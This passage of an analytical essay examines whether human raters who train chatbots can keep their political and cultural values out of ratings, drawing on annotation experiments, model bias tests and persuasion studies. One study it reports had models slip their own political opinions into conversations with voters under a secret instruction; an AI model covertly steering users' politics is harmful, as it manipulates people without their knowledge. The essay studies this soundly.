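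A rater working from such a document has to turn a rule for the model into a rule for rating. "Assume an objective point of view" describes a good answer, but raters could apply it by judging procedure, by checking themselves for agreement, or by asking what most people would consider objective. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* is a little more specific. It says the aim of objectivity is to help users explore several perspectives, especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete. But A and B each present more than one perspective, so a rater still can't choose between them on this basis.

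OpenAI has continued to revise these rules and add commitments. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT shouldn't be politically biased in any direction. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presented the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. It also highlighted OpenAI's promise never to use system messages, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise covers deliberate interference by the company, not how raters should handle their own preferences.

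OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises. This matters for contested questions because people often build disputed claims into them. If a user asks why their country should admit more refugees when refugees are ruining its schools, a rater has to decide whether the claim about schools is false, unsupported, or partly a judgment about what schools are for. Good data would settle some of this, but raters who agree on the data may still disagree about whether "ruining" is a fair description.

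### Why culture is harder to exclude than party politics

Google treats political and cultural values differently in its instructions to the people who judge its search results. It has about 16,000 of these raters, according to its overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) tells them not to base ratings on their personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views, a line that Search Engine Land (2019) reported as a new addition. The next sentence in the guidelines tells raters to use their best judgment and "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale", meaning the place whose users they represent.

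This is a different job from comparing a chatbot's answers. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its search engine works and to supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results. The two jobs overlap somewhat, though. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* explains that a 2025 update added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results.

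Google's short passage combines three of the five tasks: applying the written instructions and examples, keeping one's own views out, and representing other people's standards. Raters can consistently ignore their own politics and follow local customs. But they have to know the language and place well, so many will be judging a culture they belong to, and their own sense of what is normal will often be their main evidence of its standards. Google also reminds raters that users differ in religion and political affiliation. On a question like refugees, a locale may have no single standard to represent.

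A search engine can partly avoid that problem by showing several pages. Google says that searches involving many perspectives need a diverse set of results, so a results page could include one article like A and another like B. A chatbot usually gives one answer, which has to put one perspective first.

Cultural values are harder to set aside than party politics, partly because people may not recognise them as values. Someone who favours admitting more refugees has probably met or read people who disagree, and knows the opinion is political. Cultural values more often feel like common sense. Suppose a user asks how to tell their manager that a plan is wrong. One reply suggests saying so plainly in the next meeting, and another suggests raising it in private as a question. One rater finds the first reply clear and the second evasive, while another finds the first rude and the second tactful.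 Both could sincerely say they had judged only tone and had no personal views to set aside.

It's also harder for raters to test whether their cultural values are affecting a rating. On a political item, they can switch the parties or positions and ask whether their rating would change. There's no obvious switch for the two replies about the manager, because the rater's own idea of good manners is what needs testing. The developer may have to compare raters from different places to see its influence, as the research on American and Indian raters did.

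Some judgments need a cultural standard, so better self-awareness would solve only part of the problem. A rater can decline to favour a party and still judge whether an answer is accurate, but a rater who drops every culture's idea of manners has no way to decide whether a reply is rude. Judging offence also depends on what some community finds offensive. Telling raters to judge only procedure doesn't help much, since that still relies partly on judging tone.

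So when raters judge politeness or offence, a company can only replace one cultural standard with another. It could use the rater's, the user's, its own, or a particular country's. Google uses the locale's. Ouyang and colleagues' raters, many of them Filipino or Bangladeshi, faced a harder problem if they were judging replies to users in other countries. A rater in Manila who sets aside Filipino manners still needs to know whether to apply American ones, OpenAI's, or the user's, and may not know where the user lives.

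The contrast with politics is one of degree. Some cultural values are easy to recognise, such as religious rules about food. Many political disputes are also cultural, as OpenAI's list of "culture war" topics shows. Political balance can need a local standard too. An answer that seems balanced in a country where most parties want to admit more refugees may seem one-sided where most want to admit fewer. But raters can often apply a rule against taking sides without deciding where the political centre is, whereas they can't judge whether a reply is rude without deciding whose manners to apply.

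## Whether raters can set their values aside

Raters can accept any of these five tasks in good faith and still do it badly. Experiments suggest that people can apply a detailed written rule very consistently, and that a specific method for checking oneself does more than a general request to be fair. They also suggest that people are poor at predicting what their political opponents would say. Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks simpler than comparing two chatbot answers.

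### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of rating instructions. The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. To make disagreement likely, the researchers chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

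Each group got different instructions:

- The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and tried to ignore what other people might think. This is descriptive annotation, in which each person gives their own view.
- The second group answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Their instructions asked for objective judgments, told them to disregard their own feelings, and linked to detailed guidelines. This is prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one written standard.
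- The third group, the control, got the same question about criteria, but with only a one-sentence definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

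kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement in the first group, calculated from the published figures, was about 67%, as expected if about four in five of its labels were the same. Agreement of 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed almost as often, 73% of the time, but if chance agreement there was 50%, their kappa would be about 0.46.

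The control group's result should worry companies most. Its members were asked a question that sounded like a request to apply a rule, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their personal feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A company that gave its raters a one-sentence definition could believe they were applying its policy when they were mostly giving their own opinions.

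Only the group with detailed guidelines was asked to set their feelings aside, so the experiment can't show whether asking them helps on its own. The request may have contributed to the group's kappa of 0.78, but the guidelines seem the more likely cause, because someone who has put aside their feelings about a borderline post still needs some basis for labelling it.

Röttger and colleagues didn't record the raters' politics, but two raters gave the same label about 94% of the time, which leaves little disagreement for politics to explain. Detailed rules can evidently override much personal variation, whatever its source.

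But high agreement doesn't make the standard neutral. If the guidelines had counted every harsh attack on a religion as hate speech, or had exempted all such attacks, 20 disciplined raters could have agreed just as closely. Röttger and colleagues describe the goal of prescriptive annotation as encoding one specific belief, and don't claim that the belief has to be impartial.

Preference raters would probably agree less than this, even with equally detailed guidelines, because comparing two long answers for accuracy, relevance, balance and tone is a broader task than deciding whether one short post is abusive and targets a protected group. Guidelines for the refugee item would have to specify which considerations come first and how much space each deserves. Raters could easily follow a rule such as "begin with the effects on the user's country", but much of the original disagreement would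 remain under a rule such as "give each side fair weight".

### Whether raters keep using the rules

Raters who agree may still not be applying the guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had four people annotate 200 sentences using 12 written criteria for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labelled each sentence as subjective or objective. The other pair never saw the labels and recorded which criteria applied to each sentence. The researchers then converted those records into labels.

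The first pair reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on. They consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences and often labeled the easy ones from memory. Their agreement rose from 0.54 on the first hundred sentences to 0.62 on the second, on a scale much like kappa. The guidelines may have been working better because the two raters had absorbed the rules well enough not to need the document, or the raters may have been applying their own criteria instead. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that the labels alone can't show which happened.

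The second pair's records show that raters can agree on a label for different reasons. After the researchers converted the pair's choices of criteria into labels, the two raters agreed at 0.46 on the first batch and 0.58 on the second. They agreed at only 0.29 and 0.39 on the criteria themselves, and in most of the cases where they chose different criteria, they still ended up with the same label. Two preference raters could likewise both choose answer A, one because a rule favoured it and the other because it opened with refugees.

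Four people are too few to show how common this is, and judging whether a sentence is subjective is not especially political. But the remedy Ruggeri and colleagues tested, requiring raters to name the rule behind each choice, would suit preference rating. A batch of 100 sentences took about 150 minutes with this method and about 60 without it. A rater can also choose first and find a rule afterwards. Ruggeri and colleagues hid the labels to prevent this, but a preference rater who sees A and B side by side will always know which answer a rule would favour.

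### Asking for fairness and teaching a method

When the guidelines don't cover a case, the company has to rely on raters' judgment. It can ask them to be fair, or it can teach them a specific procedure. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared these approaches in two experiments. One examined how people evaluate new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept findings that support their views and look for flaws in those that don't. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for signs that the impression is right.

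In two experiments, researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made opposite possibilities more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected bias more than the request for fairness did.

Participants' wish to please the experimenters doesn't easily explain the result, because the request for fairness made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted and still worked less well. Lord and colleagues suggest that bias often comes from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. People who fail in this way may already feel they are being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

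This exercise carries over best to judging evidence within an answer. A trainer could use it with the rater who faulted one small study about refugees but accepted another. It carries over less well to a long run of ratings. Participants in an experiment make a few judgments soon after reading the instructions, while a paid rater may have to repeat the exercise hundreds of times under time pressure. The people in Ruggeri and colleagues' study were already consulting their guidelines less after two batches.

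Specific prompts have also helped in labelling work. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't reliably eliminate it.

A company could also pay raters a bonus for accuracy, which makes sense when someone can check the answer. A rater who wishes refugees' employment rate were higher would lose the bonus by marking down the answer with the true figure. But the choice between A and B has no correct answer. The company could reward raters for matching its own staff or the majority of other raters, but raters would then earn most by guessing what those people prefer. The bonus would reward conformity to those people's values, which could be as partisan as the rater's own.

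Courts also depend on people setting their sympathies aside, but they do more than instruct people to do so. Jurors discuss a single case together and can object if one of them seems to be deciding on sympathy alone, whereas raters usually work through many items by themselves. Judges are more like raters because they apply written rules to many cases, but they have years of legal training, often have to give public reasons, and know that a higher court may overturn them. If judges keep their politics out of their decisions better than lay people do, any of those differences could explain it. A short onboarding course reproduces hardly any of them, though the written justifications on Project Lily come close to judges' public reasons.

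### Why careful raters still disagree

Good reasoning habits can make raters handle evidence more evenly, but they don't determine how raters should weigh one value against another. Even if two raters considered the opposite on every factual claim in the refugee item, one could still put danger to outsiders first and choose A, while the other put duties to residents first and chose B.

Raters could apply the same method to their values. The rater who chose A could imagine putting residents first, and would realise that B would then look better. The rater would then know that the preference for A depends on a value and isn't simply a judgment of quality. But however well the rater reasons, this doesn't show which value should decide the rating, so the guidelines have to settle that. The rater should record a tie if they say not to reward agreement, but should still choose A if they ask for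 the rater's own considered view.

Better reasoning can even increase disagreement. Suppose eight of ten raters choose A and two choose B. Three of the eight put residents first, but choose A because they mistakenly believe that B exaggerates the cost of housing. Training corrects the mistake, the three switch to B, and the group splits evenly. A company that judged its training by inter-rater agreement would count this as a failure, although the ratings now reflect fewer factual errors.

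Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, unclear rules or unchecked facts. A company could therefore ask raters to state their factual assumptions separately from their preference, and to repeat the comparison later. If raters with the same assumptions still split the same way, differing values become the more likely explanation.

### Judging on behalf of political opponents

Some neutrality instructions ask raters to predict other people's judgments. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Americans do this across political lines. Raters read comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They judged whether each comment offended them and predicted whether it would offend people with other political identities.

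The main study had 753 raters: 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. Weerasooriya and colleagues needed quotas to get this balance. In their pilot, which had no quotas, 66% of raters were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. In the main study, each comment went to about 20 raters, at least six from each group. The collection included 1,110 general comments, plus about 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns.

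Weerasooriya and colleagues report one kappa for how well a group's own ratings match another group's, and a second for how well its predictions of the other group's ratings match the actual ones. If people can take their opponents' perspective, the second kappa should be much higher.

| Raters and the group they predicted | General: own ratings | General: predictions | Abortion: own ratings | Abortion: predictions |
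|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

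On general comments, trying to predict another group's ratings made almost no difference to how well raters matched them. Agreement with Democrats' ratings was 0.34 for Republicans' own ratings and 0.38 for their predictions. On abortion comments, all six sets of predictions matched the other group's ratings less well than the raters' own ratings did. Most of those differences are small enough to be noise, but two are large. Independents and Republicans largely agreed about which of these comments were offensive, but each group seems to have expected the other to disagree.

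People can also share a mistaken picture of a third group. Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well, at 0.57, on which abortion comments would offend Democrats, but their predictions matched Democrats' actual ratings no better than chance. A company that had hired only Republicans and Independents to represent Democrats would have seen the highest agreement in the data set, even though the predictions were inaccurate.

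The results for guns are harder to interpret, because nearly every kappa was close to zero, including those for people's own ratings. Political division could explain some of that. But Independents and Republicans, who agreed reasonably well on the other comments, also had a kappa of −0.03 on guns. Careless rating could have contributed. So could a lopsided mix of comments, since kappa can be low when nearly all the labels are the same.

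One comment in the collection said Donald Trump and others involved in what it called "the insurrection" should go to prison. Most Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but most Independents weren't offended. Members of a targeted group may also be less united than outsiders expect. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) describe a comment that mocked Democrats by linking abortions to Covid deaths. All the Independents who rated it found it offensive, along with 78% of the Republicans but only 66% of the Democrats. With so few raters per comment, one or two people could account for much of that difference.

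The two studies analyse the same collection but disagree about who predicts worst. Weerasooriya and colleagues report that Republicans do. Pandita and colleagues, who used other measures of agreement, describe Democrats as the most isolated. On one of their measures, which compares majority verdicts, Democrats' predictions for Republicans scored 0.247, the lowest of the six combinations, while Independents' predictions for Republicans scored 0.354. Because the ranking changes with the measure, it is weak evidence that either party understands the other less well. It is safer to conclude that both predict poorly.

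Some of the error came from unreliable raters. When Pandita and colleagues removed 25 people with low quality scores, spread almost evenly across the three groups, nearly all the agreement figures rose. The figure for Democrats' predictions for Independents went from 0.268 to 0.353. But raters score higher when they agree with other raters, so the filter may also have removed careful people with unusual opinions.

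Pandita and colleagues suggest that a company on a limited budget could use Independents to approximate the views of both parties. That might be good enough for general comments, but Independents' predictions for Democrats scored 0.00 on abortion, one of the issues where a company would most want both sides' views. Asking Democrats directly would be safer.

Predicting offence is different from predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and these raters worked fast, taking a median of 23 minutes for 30 comments. They might have done better with more time or with feedback on their past predictions. Still, a company that asks for predictions should check a sample against what the other group actually says, rather than rely on high agreement among the predictors.

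### What tests of finished models can show

Instead of studying what raters can do, developers could test whether their models have become less slanted. OpenAI published such a test in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On the US border, for example, the liberal version is an objection to "racist border militarization", the conservative version is a claim that the country is being invaded, and the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

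Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It looked for five problems:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Selective coverage is the closest of these to the refugee item, though a grader might reasonably find nothing wrong with either A or B.

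Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts caused more bias than neutral ones, and strongly charged liberal prompts caused the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't political, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred concerned a political question, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI defined bias, built the models and supplied the grader, so outside replication would make the results more convincing.

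Anthropic's published test instead pairs requests from opposite sides of a dispute and checks whether the model treats them comparably, by helping with both or declining both. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several recent models and built a harder one with 50 pairs of American political topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. That test scores whether a model frames both topics in a pair symmetrically and whether its answers are substantively helpful.

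| Model | Anthropic's paired test | Symmetrical framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before Phan and colleagues' training | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after that training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

A model can do well on one test of neutrality and badly on another. GPT-5.5 treated opposing requests comparably 90% of the time in Anthropic's test, but scored only 38% for symmetrical framing. For instance, it might criticise two politicians when asked, but soften one criticism with caveats. These percentages also depend on how an AI judge assesses symmetry. GPT-5.5 scored the responses in Phan and colleagues' own test, although they report that other leading models ranked the systems in the same order.

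Neither OpenAI's results nor the scores on Anthropic's test isolate the effect of training raters. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in far more than its raters' instructions, and Gemini and Grok come from companies with different data, guidelines and methods. Any of these differences could explain a better score. A company might also train its raters well and still have its model score poorly because of slant from pre-training.

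The last two rows of the table show more clearly that slant can fall a long way even if no rater has learned to set their values aside. Phan and colleagues changed Qwen's behaviour using roughly 1,000 training prompts and no human labels of political slant. For the half of the prompts that dealt with framing, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and another model gave the highest reward to answers that were helpful and fell midway between the two. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the two reference answers aren't equally partisan, the midpoint is slanted too.

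Phan and colleagues also gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes. Framing became more symmetrical, but helpfulness fell at about the same rate, so the average of the two scores hardly changed. Models aren't raters, but this result is a reason to check whether raters told only to be neutral start rewarding cautious answers that say very little.

### An experiment that would isolate rater training

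To find out whether training raters makes a model more neutral, researchers would have to randomize the training and keep everything else the same. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Recruit raters with a wide range of political views and record those views. Within each political group, randomly assign people to ordinary guidelines, ordinary guidelines plus a request to set their views aside, practice in considering the opposite, or detailed rules for contested questions.
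2. Have every group compare the same pairs of answers. Include pairs like A and B, pairs with one one-sided answer, and factual pairs on which a good rater should take a side.
3. Train a separate model on each group's ratings, starting from the same base model and using the same method and penalty weight.
4. Test the models on new questions. People from across the political spectrum should judge the answers for slant and usefulness without knowing which training the raters had.

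The second step would show whether the training changed the ratings, and the fourth whether that change reached the model. Without both, a disappointing result would be hard to interpret, because raters might have ignored the training or followed it perfectly while the base model's slant remained. The factual pairs would show whether raters had learned to avoid taking sides even when one side was wrong.

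The experiment would have to be fairly large. If one kind of training moved raters from a 55/45 split to an even one, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take nearly 1,600 independent ratings per group by the usual statistical standards. One person's ratings aren't independent of each other, so the researchers would need many raters rather than more ratings from a few. They should also train several models per group on different samples of raters, because two models can differ by chance even when the rater training had no effect.

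Existing studies cover parts of this design. Röttger and colleagues randomized the instructions but didn't train a chatbot on the resulting labels. Ali and colleagues trained models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, but they compared groups of people, not ways of training raters. Phan and colleagues reduced a model's slant by using an AI judge in place of human raters. None of these studies tested whether teaching human raters to set their values aside makes the resulting model less slanted.

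## The case for impartial raters

Companies may have good reason to ask raters to be impartial, although nobody has yet shown that training them to be so makes a model less slanted. Leagues are right to tell referees not to favour a team, even though referees are sometimes biased. Four arguments support asking the same of raters. They rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

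### Raters have no mandate from users

Settling a contested question on behalf of others takes authority that raters don't have. Users didn't choose them, can't remove them and usually don't know who they are. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who flagged sensitive text and ranked answers much as the researchers did. Neither skill entitles them to decide, for everyone who asks, whether danger abroad matters more than costs at home. On this argument, a rater who picks answer A for that reason is making a decision that belongs to someone else.

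In its 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that many decisions about its models' default behaviour and outer limits "should be made collectively", and that trying to make them all alone would fail a commitment in its charter to avoid undue concentration of power. It had recently begun asking for public comments on AI in education and planned to do the same for model behaviour. If the company lacks the standing to settle these questions alone, its contractors surely lack it too.

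But the raters' lack of a mandate is as good a reason to hire different raters as to make the current ones withhold their views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a method that could supply a better pool, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Raters recruited and prepared this way would have a better claim to speak for the public than the staff who write the guidelines, so telling them to withhold their views would defeat the purpose of recruiting them.

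One reply is that companies aren't known to have a representative pool of raters, and that building one would be hard. When Weerasooriya and colleagues recruited Americans without quotas, two thirds were Democrats. A chatbot used around the world would also need raters from many countries. Even a representative pool wouldn't protect minorities, because training can turn a 60/40 split among raters into a model that nearly always gives the answer the majority prefers.

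That second reply is a complaint about how developers combine ratings, and a better method might deal with it. So the argument from mandate is strong against a small or unrepresentative group of contractors but much weaker against a carefully drawn sample. It also doesn't settle who should decide instead. If the raters defer to the company's guidelines, the decision passes to another group that users didn't choose.

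### One model serves people who disagree

The same chatbot answers people who want their country to admit more refugees and people who want it to admit fewer. A newspaper reader usually knows the paper's politics and can buy a different one, but a chatbot's user may not know which way it leans. If talking to it changes people's opinions, raters who reward answers they agree with could help one side of a dispute at the other's expense without either side knowing.

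Before Joe Biden left the 2024 US presidential race, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about opinions in *Hidden Persuaders*. They had 695 registered voters discuss Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. Another 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation or writing task.

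Among those who talked to a model, Biden's lead in voting intentions grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, a net change of about 27 votes. Roughly 16 of those came from the 66 people who started out undecided. The average points Trump supporters gave Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6, while Biden supporters didn't change significantly. Compared with the writing group, talking to a model added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's share, depending on the model.

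The conversations were unusual, however, because Potter and colleagues told the models to include their own subjective thoughts on the candidates' policies in every reply and to keep that instruction secret. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. A chatbot that followed OpenAI's "culture war" rules would not have given such opinions.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models that argue a side with models that simply discuss a topic. Their 1,523 American participants each considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before stating a position on a proposal, participants sometimes talked for three minutes with a model whose survey answers leaned to one side of that topic. Some of those models were told to argue that side, and others were told only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.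 For comparison, participants sometimes talked to a model told to present both sides, or to no model.

Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 percentage points, a tiny movement away from the model's side. Instructing models to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points. The balanced model, like those that behaved naturally, made no detectable difference.

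The natural conversations are the better guide here because raters' preferences give a model a habit of emphasizing certain things rather than an instruction to campaign. In everyday use, that habit may also be weaker than survey tests suggest. When Aldahoul and colleagues put questions from 883 real ChatGPT conversations to five other models, a panel of AI judges classed 64% to 80% of the replies as neutral, depending on the model. Anyone who defends impartial raters on the grounds of mass persuasion needs to account for this result.

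The result doesn't rule out a small effect. Going by how the study's other results convert into percentage points, the margin of error runs from about −1.7 to +1.4 points, while the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as meaningful is nearly 4. They could therefore have missed a one-point shift, which is enough to decide a close election. They also measured opinions immediately after a single short conversation. They acknowledge that small shifts might fade within weeks, or that daily use of the same chatbot might keep renewing them.

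A deeper objection is that changing someone's mind isn't unfair. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, a pattern that did not appear in the travel group. If people shift roughly as they do after hearing balanced evidence and talking to opponents, some of the model's influence may be good for them.

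This evidence is encouraging but limited. Just over half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, which is not a typical political topic. Unlike the deliberative polls, the conversations with models didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The study also doesn't contradict Aldahoul and colleagues, who looked for movement toward the model's own side, because people can change their minds in many directions without drifting toward either party.

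Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that training a model never to change anyone's mind would teach it to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone. The argument from equal treatment therefore has to be that a model's influence shouldn't depend on whose politics its raters share, not that models should have no influence.

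Equal treatment is easier to defend as a way of serving users fairly than as a way of preventing persuasion. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looking for information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations. Suppose two people ask for help with a letter to their representative, one in favour of admitting more refugees and one against. If raters give higher scores to letters they agree with, one of these people will get a better letter, which is unfair even if neither letter changes anyone's mind.

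Visible slant can also make a model less useful to the people it seems to oppose. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy question with a version of ChatGPT. Each disagreed with the consensus among economists, which the model had instructions to defend truthfully. The model persuaded people less when they perceived it as biased. That protects users from propaganda, but a person who distrusts a chatbot's politics may also ignore it when it is right.

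A model can treat two people equally without treating their claims as equally true. This addresses the objection that the two sides of a dispute don't always deserve equal treatment, because one may have its facts wrong. Stray bases fairness on "the equal dignity of the people" who hold opposing views, not on the views being equally good. If the letter against admission contains a false crime figure, raters should mark it down, provided they would do the same for a false figure in the other letter.

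### Outsiders can challenge a written rule

Suppose a model usually opens its answers about immigration with the refugees' situation, and a group that wants lower immigration complains. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that begin with the people a decision affects most, the group can quote that rule, explain why it favours one side and propose another. The company can then rewrite one sentence and send it to every rater the next day. If the habit comes from the private convictions of several thousand contractors, there is no written rule for the group to challenge or the company to change.

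The accountability argument for impartial raters rests on the premises that a company should answer for how its model handles contested questions, and that outsiders can hold it to account only for decisions they can identify and dispute. OpenAI appealed to the same principle when it released its "culture war" rules, writing that technology companies must be accountable for "producing policies that stand up to scrutiny".

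Publishing the rules for raters works only if the rules control the ratings. Röttger and colleagues found that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. If a company published a single sentence about neutrality, the public could end up debating a rule that its raters barely used.

Companies often don't publish their guidelines, which weakens the case for impartial raters. OpenAI, for example, released only a portion of its own in 2023. A secret, slanted rule can do more damage than raters' private leanings, which partly cancel each other out.

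Even secret rating guidelines are written down, so an employee can object to them, a court or regulator may be able to demand them, and an auditor can compare them with a sample of ratings. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was exploring outside audits of its safety and policy work. Secrecy takes away most of the public's ability to challenge the guidelines, but a company that wants to correct its model can still find the faulty instruction.

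Raters' leanings are not completely hidden either, since a company could survey its raters about their politics and publish the totals, along with how each group rated contested items. OpenAI said it was working on releasing combined demographic figures for its reviewers, although a 2025 survey found none for GPT-4 or later models. These figures would help the public spot an unbalanced workforce, but they would be less useful to someone disputing a particular pattern in the model's answers. Knowing that 60% of raters lean left, for example, would not explain why raters preferred answer A, so a critic would have no reasoning to rebut.

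### Other jobs require people to set their views aside

Some roles that give people influence over others come with a duty to keep personal opinions out of the work. Judges apply laws they would have voted against, civil servants carry out the policies of ministers they dislike, and Wikipedia expects its volunteer editors to write from a neutral point of view. Raters also influence other people, so they might have the same duty.

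Wikipedia's editors are the closest match to raters, because they also decide what comes first in a text and how much space each part gets. In the policy passage Stray quotes, the goal is an article that all the main participants in a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views, as complete as the context allows. Editors can do this even if they have strong opinions. They also have to use judgment, for example about which positions are too marginal to include.

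The comparison is less flattering to rating work when it includes what surrounds each job.

| Role | Standard they apply | Who can see their reasons | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The law | Usually the parties, often the public | A higher court |
| Civil servant | The policy of an elected government | Colleagues and ministers, sometimes the public | Ministers, who answer to voters |
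| Wikipedia editor | A public neutrality policy | Anyone who reads the edit history and discussion page | Any other editor |
| Preference rater | Company guidelines, often confidential | The company, if it asks for reasons | The company, sometimes through another contractor |

The losing party in a court case can read the judgment and appeal, so it doesn't have to take the judge's impartiality on trust. A user who receives a model's answer will never see the ratings behind it, and there may have been no second rater to disagree with them. Civil servants who keep quiet about their own politics leave decisions to a government that voters can remove, whereas raters who do so leave them to a company.

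Raters should still keep their politics out of their ratings. A partisan rating that nobody will review is more dangerous than a partisan judgment that a higher court can overturn, so raters' self-restraint matters more when safeguards are missing. It is also harder for the public to trust. A company that compares its raters to judges should therefore adopt some of the safeguards that apply to judges, such as recorded reasons, a second rater on contested items and a way for users to dispute the result.

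Critics can also say that judges are the wrong comparison. Pollsters don't ask respondents to set their opinions aside, because those opinions are what they want to measure. The 3,603 people in five countries who rated answers by their own opinions were more like poll respondents than judges, and they did nothing improper by following their values.

The critics are right that rating work has no inherent set of duties. A rater's duties depend on what the company hired them to do and what it has told its users. If the company has promised users a model that favours no political group, and told its raters to apply a common standard, a rater who quietly rewards their own side breaks a commitment that other people rely on. The argument from professional role gives raters no reason to withhold their honest opinions if the company has asked for them.

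### A modest aim and an ambitious one

Impartiality can mean the modest goal that no rater should reward an answer for agreeing with them, or the more ambitious goal that ratings should contain no values at all. Some critics consider the second goal impossible.

An idea from John Rawls makes the modest aim more precise. In Stray's summary, Rawls argued that citizens in a democracy should justify their positions to one another with arguments and evidence that any citizen could reasonably accept. Rawls was writing about political argument, but a rater can apply the same test. If a rater prefers response A because it explains asylum law more clearly, someone who wants fewer refugees could accept that reason. They could not be expected to accept "A starts with what really matters" if the two sides disagree about what really matters.

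The argument from mandate supports the modest aim, at least for raters who don't represent anyone. It doesn't support the ambitious one, because it rules out only values imposed by people without the standing to do so, and allows values chosen through a fair public process. The argument from accountability has the same limit, since a written standard makes values easier to find and dispute but doesn't remove them. The work of judges and Wikipedia editors isn't value-free either, because laws are full of value judgments, and so is a policy of representing each side of a dispute fairly.

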